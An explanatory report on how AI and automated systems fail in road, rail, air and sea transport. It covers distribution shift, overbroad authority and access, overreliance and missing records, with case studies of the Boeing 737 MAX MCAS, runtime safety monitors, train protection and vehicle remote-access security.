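# How AI Fails in Road, Rail, Air and Sea Transport: Permissions, Records, Overreliance and Unfamiliar Conditions

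## Where AI sits in transport systems and how it can fail without a wrong output

Artificial intelligence in transport mostly turns sensor readings or traffic data into judgements, such as that a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, that a shape is a buoy, or that a block of airspace will be too full by four o'clock. Other software or a person then acts on the judgement. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper for the US Department of Transportation, sorts the tasks into classification (identifying an object), detection (determining whether something has happened) and prediction (estimating how traffic or the wear on a part will develop).

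Much transport automation involves no AI in this sense. An autopilot that holds an altitude, for example, follows rules that engineers wrote and can check. With machine learning, engineers assemble examples, and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a model until its errors on those examples become small. The National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that the output is therefore always approximate, and that a model with no errors on its training examples may still get a new image wrong.

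A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people, damage property or harm the environment. A single car can use AI for both harmless and safety-critical tasks. Yu and colleagues put entertainment recommendations at the harmless end, traffic prediction for navigation in the middle, and obstacle detection for collision avoidance at the safety-critical end. These categories overlap somewhat, since a bad route can leave a vehicle stranded somewhere dangerous.

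AI in transport fails most obviously through wrong outputs, such as missing a pedestrian or misreading a signal. But people can also be harmed while every component does what its makers tested it to do. Following one system from end to end helps show how.

### One control loop

According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitalisation programme, the train in the AutomatedTrain test project starts moving once its on-board signalling unit passes on a "movement authority", which is permission to run as far as a given point. An object detection system then monitors the track. Another on-board unit uses zones, each with a reaction that engineers set in advance, to trigger an acoustic warning, the service brake or the emergency brake. To avoid braking for things that are not there, the software compares the sensor data with a digital description of the line. Under current standards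 the project plans no safety function based on machine learning, so the system does not classify what it detects, and it responds in the same way to a deer and a shopping trolley.

Replacing the detector with a trained model gives the basic loop of a driverless car. Sensors collect data, the model turns the data into a list of objects, a decision function picks an action, and the controls carry it out. A human supervisor, on board or remote, watches and can step in. A recorder stores some of what happened. Each of the four failures occurs at a different point in this loop.

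**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. It enters between the sensors and the model. For example, the camera and software may work as built, but the images are of a kind the training set lacked. The National Academies committee warns that a learned model cannot be trusted on such inputs, and that existing methods have difficulty even detecting them.

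**Excess authority or access** occurs between the decision and the controls. Authority is how far, how fast and how often an automated function may move the controls. Access permission is the right of a person, a program or an AI system to read data from a vehicle or network or send commands to it. If either exceeds what the task needs, a small mistake or an intruder can do more damage than would otherwise be possible. The remedy is least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the permissions their task needs.

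**Overreliance** is a failure of human supervision in which people depend on automation more than its reliability in the situation justifies. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe a plausible mechanism in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. Each satisfactory use raises a person's reliance, while severe failures may be too rare to lower it again, so the gap between actual and justified reliance grows until an important case exposes it. The paper is a perspective piece about AI in general, with no measurements of its own and nothing specific to drivers or pilots.

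**A missing record** is a failure at the recorder. Investigators cannot explain an accident without a record of what the sensors delivered, what the software commanded and who was in control. Learned models make this harder. *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) reports interviews with ten specialists in aviation safety and AI, one of whom called it "almost impossible to backtrack" through an AI-related failure. When the record is incomplete, the cause of an accident can go uncorrected and lead to another.

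### A harbour shuttle in fog

An invented example combines all four problems. A town runs a small self-steering ferry across its harbour, using a trained detector to find other boats in camera images. In trials over a sunny summer, the detector found 997 of 1,000 boats, above the 990 required by the contract, and it continues to meet that standard on every clear day. The software is allowed to steer anywhere in the harbour, although the timetable requires only one 600-metre crossing. An attendant rides along to watch the water, but after four months without an incident he mostly sells tickets. The log records position and speed, but not whether the software or the attendant was steering.

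In October the first fog arrives. The software has steered the ferry around a moored barge and well outside the usual crossing, into water where a rowing club trains. The detector runs exactly as it did in August but returns an empty list, because nothing in the grey picture resembles the boats in its training images. The attendant looks up when he hears shouting. Afterwards the investigators find a sharp turn in the log three seconds before the impact, but they cannot tell whether the software or the attendant made it. They need to know which repair to make, because the detector picked up the rowing boat late if the software turned the ferry, but may have missed it entirely if the attendant did.

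The detector missed a boat in the harbour, but this did not breach its specification, because the contract covered only clear weather. On the afternoon before the fog, every output was right, yet the ferry already had too much freedom to move, its log recorded too little, and its attendant had stopped looking. Confining the ferry to its crossing would probably have prevented this collision without any change to the detector.

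### Why a sound component can belong to an unsafe system

Traditional safety engineering looks for faults, such as a broken part or a program that departs from its specification, but the ferry had none. Road vehicle engineers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities, or misuse that their makers could have foreseen. The ferry could face both, since fog is beyond its capabilities and a bored attendant counts as foreseeable misuse.

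The usual formula for risk shows why testing the detector could never settle the matter. Yu and colleagues write it as

R = P × S,

where P is the probability of a hazard and S is the severity of its consequences. A detector's test score helps to estimate P, and only for conditions like those of the test. S depends on facts outside the detector, such as the speed of the vehicle, the authority of the software over the controls and the readiness of anyone to intervene. This is why Yu and colleagues want engineers to assess risk twice, for each component to find the worst hazards and for the whole system to find out whether the total is acceptable.

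The system-level remedies also lower either P or S. Designers can lower P by making the surroundings simpler, for example by letting cars drive themselves only on motorways, running trains on a protected track, or flying aircraft only on routes that the training data cover. They can lower S by giving the AI less to do, such as perception but not steering, and by backing it up with a human operator or a runtime monitor, which is a simple, separately verified function that overrides the AI near a safety limit. The human backup is the weak point, because an operator who relies too much on the AI stops paying attention, and the risk reduction that the engineer counted on is lost.

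Better models help, though perhaps less than hoped. The National Academies committee notes that an error rate of 5 per cent is considered excellent on ImageNet, an image recognition test, while safety engineers expect critical subsystems to have failure rates below one in a billion. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts mislabelled pictures and the second counts failures of a whole subsystem, which can combine several sensors and many successive images. Even so, the committee judges the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone, so the rest of the system has to cope with occasional perception errors.

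### Who is driving, and under what conditions

The standard terms for automation in road vehicles come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its levels describe how driving is divided between the system and the person, not how well either does it.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Basic aids such as anti-lock brakes | Drives |
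| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, not both | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed in some conditions | Watches the road and remains responsible |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving in some conditions | May stop watching, but must take over on request |
| 4, high automation | Does all the driving within a predefined domain | Nothing, inside that domain |
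| 5, full automation | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

The important change comes at Level 3. From that level up, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no driver watching. At lower levels, a driver must watch the road at all times.

Those stated conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the road types, weather, speeds and places its makers designed it for. One ODD might be daytime driving on dry motorways. An ODD is a written description and may not match what the model learned. The National Academies committee points out that the coverage of training data is hard to define, partly because many projects reuse data collected for another purpose. A car on a dry motorway at noon is inside the example ODD, but if a boat has fallen off a trailer in front of it, the situation may well be unlike anything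 in its training data.

Rail and aviation have their own scales of automation. Railways use grades of automation (GoA). Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, describes GoA3 and GoA4 as fully automated operation without a driver, and at GoA4 the train needs no staff on board. In aviation, Hayes and Skogstad report that the European regulator EASA distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that works in a team with them, and advanced automation, in whose final stage no human can override the AI's decisions. EASA does not expect advanced automation before 2035.

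All these scales are based on the difference between advice and control. If software controls the vehicle, an error directly affects the brakes or the rudder, so the limits on the software's authority matter most. Advice goes to a person first, who can catch errors as long as they keep checking it.

### What AI does in each mode today

On the road, partial automation handles lane following and speed in ordinary cars while a driver supervises, and robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. McMurray (2026), in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, reports that vehicles from Waymo, Tesla and Zoox have overtaken American rail in automation. The difficulty of the task would suggest the opposite, since Yu and colleagues rate a shuttle on its own guideway as a low-complexity environment, a motorway as moderate and a city street as high.

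Rail automation has an older and a newer form. Honolulu already has a fully automated line, and officials in Washington recently advanced a plan that could let computers fully control one of the city's metro lines. Washington's trains had some automated features when the system opened 50 years ago. The operator turned them off after a fatal crash in 2009 and has restored them over the past two years. Automation that old is conventional, and it has little need to recognise obstacles because the track is closed.

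Open railway lines are harder, because people, animals and vehicles can get onto them. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes a Dutch trial that ran a converted passenger train between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. The train used stereo cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect signals and obstacles. Staff at a centre in Utrecht could drive it remotely if the conditions for driverless running no longer held. The team completed 49 driverless runs, which showed that the whole system can work on a real line but were too few to show much about rare events. Even if all 49 were flawless, the failure rate could still be as high as one run in seventeen, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. German engineers are moving more slowly. On their 2026 test runs, a qualified driver drives the train and the obstacle detection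 only runs in the background, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland. Railway Technology reports that a consortium led by Siemens Mobility intends to test AI-based obstacle detection in daily service on Berlin's S-Bahn, with vehicle trials planned for 2028.

Aviation has kept AI furthest from the controls. Hayes and Skogstad found in 2025 that both Europe and the United States limited AI to uses that are not safety-critical and did not allow it to learn during flight. An aircraft may collect new data on every trip, but the software can incorporate the data only after further development and a new certification. Near-term applications for pilots advise them and reduce their workload, and the pilot in command remains responsible.

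Airlines and air traffic managers already use AI on the ground for daily planning. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines use it to help choose routes. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), the airline's Bret Peyton recalls that they were sceptical until the company convinced them that it was "a decision-making aid". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, has a larger tool named SMART, which combines about 200 data streams to predict congestion. In November 2026 the agency extended it to all 22 of its en route control centres. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that specialists in Washington analyse the output and send a proposal to a national command centre in Virginia, which forwards it to local facilities, where managers decide whether to use it. Controllers remain responsible for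 keeping aircraft separated, and the FAA calls the tool a "planning layer" in *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*.

With so many people involved, a sudden dangerous command is unlikely, but each person also has a reason to assume that somebody earlier did the checking. The early results that the FAA has published concern efficiency. They cover 180 rerouted flights, which saved an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the tool until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. Ryan notes that the announcement of the expansion did not address their questions about testing and training.

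At sea, AI typically serves as an extra lookout. Radar can miss small or low objects, especially close to the ship, and the automatic identification system (AIS) shows only vessels with an active transponder. In MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026), two manufacturers announce a plan to fill this gap with software that classifies objects in optical and thermal camera images, such as debris or a person in the water. They intend to build it into a navigation suite that also plans courses to avoid collisions, which would bring its output closer to steering decisions. The announcement contains no performance figures.

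Most such products still assist the crew on the bridge, though The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes a shipping company that is considering leaving the bridge unmanned on the open ocean. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, writes about uncrewed vessels that steer themselves and alert navigators on shore when they need support. Crewed ships make up nearly all of today's traffic, and for them the harder case may be one that Tsipursky presents to trainers in *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, in which an AI watchkeeping tool marks a contact as routine but a junior officer's own observation suggests otherwise. The software does not control the rudder, so whether the ship turns depends on how ready the officer is to disagree with it.

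## How much control an automated function is given

When software moves a rudder or a brake itself, engineers have to decide how much authority to give it. They can limit how large each movement is, how fast it is, and how many times the software may act before something resets it. They can also limit the conditions in which it may act. For a partial automation system such as Ford's BlueCruise, these include the speeds a driver can set and whether the system works in roadworks.

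The best documented case of badly set limits is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX. It contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed 157. MCAS used no machine learning. Boeing's engineers specified its rules, and the software followed them on both flights.

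### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall and in tight turns, these engines make the pilot's control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the wing stalls if this angle is too large. MCAS works only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up.

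Boeing first limited each MCAS command to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, out of a possible 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash. In 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more stabiliser movement at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and 0.65 degrees at high speed. These limits applied to each command but not to the total movement, because MCAS started each movement from the stabiliser's current position. According to KNKT, two uncorrected commands were enough to move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

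Pilots could stop an MCAS command with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But using the switches reset MCAS, and if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. So if a pilot trimmed only briefly each time, the stabiliser ended each cycle further nose-down than the last.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, and MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On the Lion Air flight it used the left sensor, a replacement that engineers had fitted the day before. That sensor read about 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error in an earlier repair. On the Ethiopian aircraft the sensor lost its vane after take-off, and the US accident investigator NTSB concluded that the vane had hit something, most likely a bird.

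Boeing also had to weaken an existing safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupts any electric command that trims the nose down. MCAS has to trim the nose down when the pilot is pulling back, so Boeing disabled that interruption while MCAS was active.

Boeing did not adequately update its hazard assessment when it raised the limit on MCAS commands. In 2012 it had simulated an unwanted command of 0.6 degrees and rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It kept that rating for the higher limit, reasoning that high speed was the more severe case and that the limit there had barely changed. KNKT's report is inconsistent about what Boeing tested after raising the limit. One passage records a simulator evaluation of the full low-speed command, with a rating of "minor", but the analysis section says that no simulator test let the stabiliser move the full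 2.5 degrees. In either case, Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading itself, which on the real flights also set off a stall warning and false airspeed and altitude alerts. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation because they assumed that pilots would trim out each command.

The rating determined how much redundancy the system needed. A "major" failure is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million. KNKT estimates, based on a single failure, that the sensor failed about once in a million hours. At that rate, one sensor was reliable enough for "major", the rating Boeing chose, but failed ten times too often for "hazardous", the next one up. Because of the rating, Boeing also did not have to do the formal analyses that trace how a single fault spreads. Boeing told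 FAA flight test staff about the larger movement but did not update the stabiliser safety assessment, so the agency's flight control specialists may not have known about it.

Boeing, following FAA guidance, had assumed that pilots would react within three seconds. Pilots could act as the backup, but they needed far longer than that. The Lion Air captain pulled the column back in under two seconds, but he used the trim switches only after ten seconds on the first activation and eight on the second. He kept the aircraft under control until he handed it to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too small. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, well above the 75 pounds that the regulations allow for short efforts. The evening before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They took three minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to switch off the electric trim,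 and they landed safely in Jakarta.

Investigators have disagreed about how much of the Ethiopian crash to attribute to the pilots. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, the Ethiopian report named the repeated MCAS commands as the single probable cause, while the NTSB wanted the crew's handling of the event included. The dispute matters less for the design, since the FAA later required that safety after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew act.

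Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, treat MCAS as a failure to set the right safety requirements, because nobody had dealt with the likelihood and consequences of a single sensor fault. They attribute no modern aircraft accident to a failure in the later step of checking that software meets its requirements. More testing of the MCAS code against its specification would have found little.

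The FAA (2020) describes the redesign in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

| Limit | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 2.5° per command, with no cap on the total | Up to 2.5° per episode of high angle of attack, and a cap on the total |
| Rate | 0.27° per second | 0.27° per second |
| Repetition | Again five seconds after the pilot trims | Once, until the angle of attack has fallen |
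| Conditions | Flaps up, manual flight, one sensor reads high | The same, and the two sensors agree to within 5.5° |

A single command can still be as large as before, because the aircraft needs one that large at low speed. Boeing set the cap on the total so that the pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the column alone. If the stabiliser reaches the cap, or if the sensors disagree for longer than a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. The one exception to the two-sensor rule is that MCAS carries on with one sensor when the aircraft's computers detect an electrical fault in the other. The FAA accepts this because a second failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and would cause at most one command.

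### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Boeing could write these limits because it knew exactly what MCAS was for. What a neural network does when it steers a car can't be described so briefly, so engineers put the limits outside the network. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies to learned controllers. A complex controller does the ordinary driving, without any guarantee of safety. A backup controller does something simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, perhaps only stopping the vehicle. A runtime monitor watches the vehicle's state and switches control to the backup when a rule requires it.

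It is hard to decide when the monitor should switch to the backup controller. Vehicles have momentum, so waiting until the vehicle is in danger is too late. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall, for example, can't brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore requires the monitor to switch while the vehicle is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup controller can keep it safe from then on.

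For a car approaching an obstacle, the line is the stopping distance:

d = vτ + v² / 2a,

where v is the speed, τ is the delay before the brakes bite and a is the braking deceleration. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², the car covers 5 metres before it begins to slow and another 12.5 while braking. The monitor must act before the clear distance falls below 17.5 metres. If it acts at 15 metres, the car still hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

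In practice the threshold has to be somewhat higher, because the car keeps moving between the monitor's checks. At ten checks a second it travels a metre between them, which raises the threshold from 17.5 to 18.5 metres. Without that extra metre, the threshold is 30 metres on a slippery road that halves the braking, and 60 metres on a dry road at twice the speed. Engineers can also use the same calculation to set a speed limit. If the sensors reliably detect obstacles only up to 30 metres away, the car should go no faster than about 13.6 m/s on the dry road.

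The main attraction of this design is that the monitor does not need to know what the obstacle is or why the neural network failed to brake. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the safety controller as a "small trusted base", meaning that engineers can concentrate their checking on a few simple parts and leave the network unverified. Nesti and colleagues tried the approach on a balancing pendulum and on a small rover with a camera and lidar, and in both cases the backup handled unsafe behaviour by the learned component. These laboratory tests give little indication of how often a monitor would intervene in traffic.

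Aviation has a standard for the same idea, under the name run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is mainly for uncrewed aircraft and covers any "complex function" that has not gone through the usual aerospace checks, including machine learning. Like Simplex, the design has a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, but it also has an input manager that checks data for consistency before the monitor uses them. Designers first set the bounds that the aircraft must never cross, then use them to work out the threshold at which the monitor acts. They may count a situation as covered only if the monitor can detect the problem and the recovery function can deal with it. A manufacturer can then improve the complex function after certification with less need to reopen the approval, which is useful for software that developers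 retrain often.

### Driving and protection on the railway

Railways have for decades separated driving a train from enforcing its limits. Automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates the train, holds its speed and brakes for the platform. Automatic train protection (ATP) receives the train's movement authority, which sets how far it may travel, and continually calculates how fast it can go and still stop within that distance. If the train exceeds that speed, ATP applies the brakes, whether ATO or a human is driving, and ATO cannot override it.

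The calculation is the same as for the car, but the distances are much longer. A train travelling at 40 m/s (144 km/h), with a two-second delay and braking at 0.7 m/s², needs more than 1,200 metres to stop. Drivers and cameras cannot reliably see that far, so protection depends on data from the signalling system.

This separation makes it comparatively easy to introduce a learned driver in rail. A neural network in the role of ATO might brake clumsily or waste energy, but ATP would still stop the train from running past the end of its authority. However, ATP can act only on the information in the signalling system, which mostly covers other trains, the position of points and the permitted speed, so it would not stop a train for a tree across an open line. The obstacle detectors on the German and Dutch test trains are meant to fill this gap, and they face the same problem as detectors in cars.

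### Authorising each action

Simplex and train protection do not interfere with the complex controller until the vehicle nears a limit. Some recent proposals would check every action before the vehicle carries it out. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews work on AI models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement, and proposes adding a layer between the model and the machine. For each proposed action, this layer would authorise it, modify it, block it, fall back to a safe behaviour, or escalate, for instance to a person.

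In his example, a model commands a warehouse robot to move towards a pallet at 1.2 m/s. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop. Its view is partly blocked, and it can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor. The layer should refuse the command, however confident the model is. It doesn't have to stop the robot altogether, because by the same formula 1 m/s would be slow enough.

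Or is most concerned with what he calls silent failures, in which every component accepts a command that rests on a false picture of the world. Suppose the robot's map is out of date and shows an aisle as empty. The instruction to fetch a pallet is harmless, so a filter for harmful requests passes it. The motor controller accepts the speed because it uses the same map. Neither checks whether the map is still reliable enough to act on. In the strictest version of the scheme, the layer allows an action only if it would be safe in every state the robot might plausibly be in, given the errors of its sensors. As the uncertainty grows, the layer permits fewer actions.

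Designs also differ in how they intervene. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts Simplex, which replaces the complex controller all at once, with designs that gradually adjust that controller's commands. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) falls between Simplex and Or's scheme, with a switch that checks both the proposed action and the vehicle's state. A recent research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), keeps the switch and relies on reachability analysis, which computes where the vehicle could soon be. This gives earlier warning than a fixed threshold, but Nesti and colleagues caution that it can need more memory and processing than a real-time system has available.

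The monitor in Or's scheme has to do much more than the one in Simplex. Besides physical limits, it would check the intent behind an instruction, the rules of the site, the reliability of the sensors and the quality of the record. Each check closes a gap but adds code to verify, and judging intent or spotting unfamiliar input may itself need a learned model. With enough of these additions, the monitor is no longer simple enough to trust. The scheme comes from Or, who heads a company called STATE16 and offers a framework and a way to compare such systems, but no experiments. For a road vehicle or a train, the physical checks seem the best place to start, because engineers can already state them exactly.

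### What limits cannot do, and what they cost

A monitor needs accurate inputs. If the distance it receives is wrong, the stopping threshold it calculates will be wrong too, and if it shares a camera with the main controller, both may miss the same pedestrian. Even train protection can fail this way. In the 2009 Washington metro crash, faulty track equipment did not detect a stopped train, so the protection system let the train behind run into it. Comparing two sensors, as the redesigned 737 MAX does, helps if one cause doesn't disable both. Fog, for example, would blind two identical cameras at once.

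The monitor can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the monitor, that protection is lost. Nesti and colleagues address this by running the neural network and the safety functions in separate compartments on one chip. A crash or an intruder in the neural network's compartment should then not reach the safety functions, although both still share the same hardware.

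A monitor that is too cautious can also cause problems. Suppose it makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It will then stop the vehicle for no reason about every 28 hours of driving, which is dangerous on a motorway and soon intolerable on a busy railway. Boeing had a milder form of this problem with the new 737 MAX software, in which two flight control computers check each other's stabiliser commands. During test flights, a warning light came on because the computers were working from slightly different data. The FAA gives a similar explanation for the 5.5-degree threshold, which it describes as wide enough to allow for normal differences between the sensors and narrow enough to catch a false reading. Switching control back and forth can also cause trouble, because a system that alternates between two stable controllers may itself be unstable. Designers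 therefore often make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away.

A backup function also needs a safe state to bring the vehicle to. A shuttle can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a ship takes a long time to stop. Backups for aircraft and ships therefore have to keep flying or steering competently, which makes them more complex and harder to verify.

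Less authority is not always safer. The original 0.6-degree limit on MCAS was too small to be effective at low speed, and when the new software switches MCAS off, the pilots lose a function that the aircraft needs to meet the regulations. Emergency braking is a more direct example. Developers are tempted to restrict it because false alarms are unpleasant and can cause rear-end collisions. Uber's developers restricted it in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In the earlier example, making the car wait one more second before braking would lengthen its stopping distance from 17.5 to 27.5 metres. If the obstacle was 17.5 metres away, the car would barely have begun to slow and would hit it at close to 9 m/s.

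## Remote access, software updates and AI assistants that can issue commands

A limit on what software may do to the brakes or the rudder protects people only while nobody can change that limit from outside. Many new cars, buses and trains have a modem through which quite a few people and programs can reach them. The manufacturer's servers collect diagnostic data and send software updates. Dealers and customer service staff look up vehicles in web portals, owners unlock their cars with a phone app, and fleet operators heat buses from a control room before the morning service. Driverless car companies also employ people to guide the cars remotely. Developers have recently begun connecting language models (AI models trained on large amounts of text) to vehicle and traffic functions, so that a driver or dispatcher can make requests in ordinary words.

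Each of these connections has a purpose, and the danger lies in access permissions that go beyond it.

### From a request to the controls

Suppose a dispatcher wants to heat a parked bus before its first run. She selects the bus on a screen, and the control room's software sends a request to a server. The server authenticates her (confirms who she is), perhaps with a password and a code from her phone. It authorises the request by checking that she may send this command to this bus. It then sends the command over the mobile network to the bus's telematics unit, the on-board computer that holds the modem and SIM card. The telematics unit sends the command to a gateway, which filters messages between the bus's internal networks. The gateway forwards it to the heating controller, which turns on the heater if the battery has enough charge.

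A permission can be too broad at any of these stages.

| Stage | What it should establish | Example of a permission that is too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Who is asking | A whole department shares one login |
| Authorisation | Whether this person may send this command to this vehicle | Any valid login can command any vehicle |
| Telematics unit | Whether the message came from the right server | The unit accepts types of command that the operator never uses |
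| Gateway | Whether the message may enter this internal network | Messages from the modem can reach the battery or the brakes |
| Controller | Whether it is safe to act now | The controller obeys even while the bus is moving |

Software updates travel along much the same path but are more powerful than commands. A command triggers something the heating controller can already do, whereas an update replaces the software that determines what the controller can do, and may also rewrite the gateway's filter. Anyone who can send any update to any part of a vehicle therefore has, in effect, all the other permissions too.

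The standard protection is a digital signature. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the vehicle uses a matching public key to reject any update that someone else wrote or altered. This stops forgeries, but it doesn't protect an operator if the manufacturer itself sends a harmful update.

### The Oslo bus tests

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, had that worry about its electric buses. In 2025 it took two of them inside a mountain to test them in isolation. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Machine learning played no part in what Ruter examined, or in the Subaru and Newag cases below.

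According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the cameras on the buses had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures to anyone. The Yutong bus, unlike the VDL bus, could receive software over the air. Its manufacturer also had access to the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform whose customers include Yutong, and the platform's provider has since dealt with them.

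According to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025), Yutong said remote control from China is technically impossible because the telematics unit has no physical link to steering, propulsion or braking. The company also said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they change only comfort functions, the user interface and diagnostic software. Operators can preheat their buses remotely, but Yutong said it has no access to that feature.

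Ruter's and Fortune's accounts of the test differ mainly over propulsion. Ruter did not say that anyone could steer or brake the bus remotely, but a bus without power can't run even if its steering is well protected. Fortune (2025) reported that the test had shown the manufacturer of the buses "could remotely turn them off", which is stronger than Ruter's own wording. Ruter found a route to the power controls, but it did not report that anyone had used it to shut a bus down, and it knew of no incident in service.

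An operator can test Yutong's statement about approval if the bus itself blocks any update that the operator has not approved. If the rule exists only on the manufacturer's servers, the operator has to trust the manufacturer to follow it.

Ruter's remedy is fairly simple because the systems in the bus are not closely integrated and only one route leads from outside to the critical functions. Ruter is putting a firewall on that route, and it can delay incoming signals to inspect an update before it reaches the bus. It compares today's buses to a car from 2016 and expects protecting them to get harder as driver support and automation integrate their systems more closely. It wants requirements in place before that happens.

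Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), a consultation paper from Norway's transport ministry, treats the weakness as a risk for any modern bus, electric or not, whatever its country of origin. The ministry considers a direct Chinese cyberattack on Chinese-brand vehicles unlikely. It is more concerned that, as the fleet becomes more concentrated, an attack on a single supplier could put a large share of Norway's buses out of action. Without new measures, the road authority expects buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation to make up about 60 per cent of the fleet by 2033.

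Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, runs 469 Chinese-built electric buses, 262 of them from Yutong. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that the consultancy EY found no documented reason for Movia to regard Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others, and that Yutong's documents met every criterion on software updates. But EY relied on questionnaires and documents and tested no buses, so its assessment can't show whether Ruter was right about the battery controls. Movia still intends to ask for clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and reporting security incidents.

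### Subaru's staff portal

In November 2024 two security researchers, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah, gained access to the web portal that Subaru's employees use to manage connected cars. Curry published an account, *Hacking Subaru*, in January 2025. He had started with the customers' phone app and found it well protected. The staff portal had much broader permissions and a weaker login, and a flaw in it let the researchers take over an employee's account.

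From that account they could look up almost any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan using only a licence plate, or the owner's surname and postcode. They could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate the car, and see where it had been over the past year to within five metres. The history for Curry's mother's car contained about 1,600 positions. With a friend's permission, they added themselves as authorised users of her car and unlocked it while she watched. She received no message about either step. An automatic alert would have given her a chance to notice the intrusion, though it would not have prevented it.

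Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after the researchers reported it. The company said in a statement that nobody had compromised customer accounts and that the researchers had permission from the friends and family whose information they viewed (Smith, 2025, *Hackers Were Able to Remotely Hijack and Track Certain Subaru Models*). It also confirmed that some employees can see location data if their job requires it (Apostol, 2025, *Subaru Starlink Vulnerability Allowed Remote Car Access and Location Tracking*).

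The repair fixed the security flaw, but the system was designed to give staff broad access. Curry observes that in the car industry an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a driver in California without setting off an alarm, because this is a normal part of the job. He writes that this "relies on trust". A dishonest employee could misuse this access even if the login had no flaws.

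### The locks in Newag's trains

A manufacturer can also build a restriction into a vehicle before delivery, so nobody needs remote access to trigger it. Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security specialists, accuses the train maker Newag of doing this. SPS, an independent workshop, had serviced several of Newag's Impuls trains and could not get them to run again. Railway Technology reports that an SPS engineer found Dragon Sector online.

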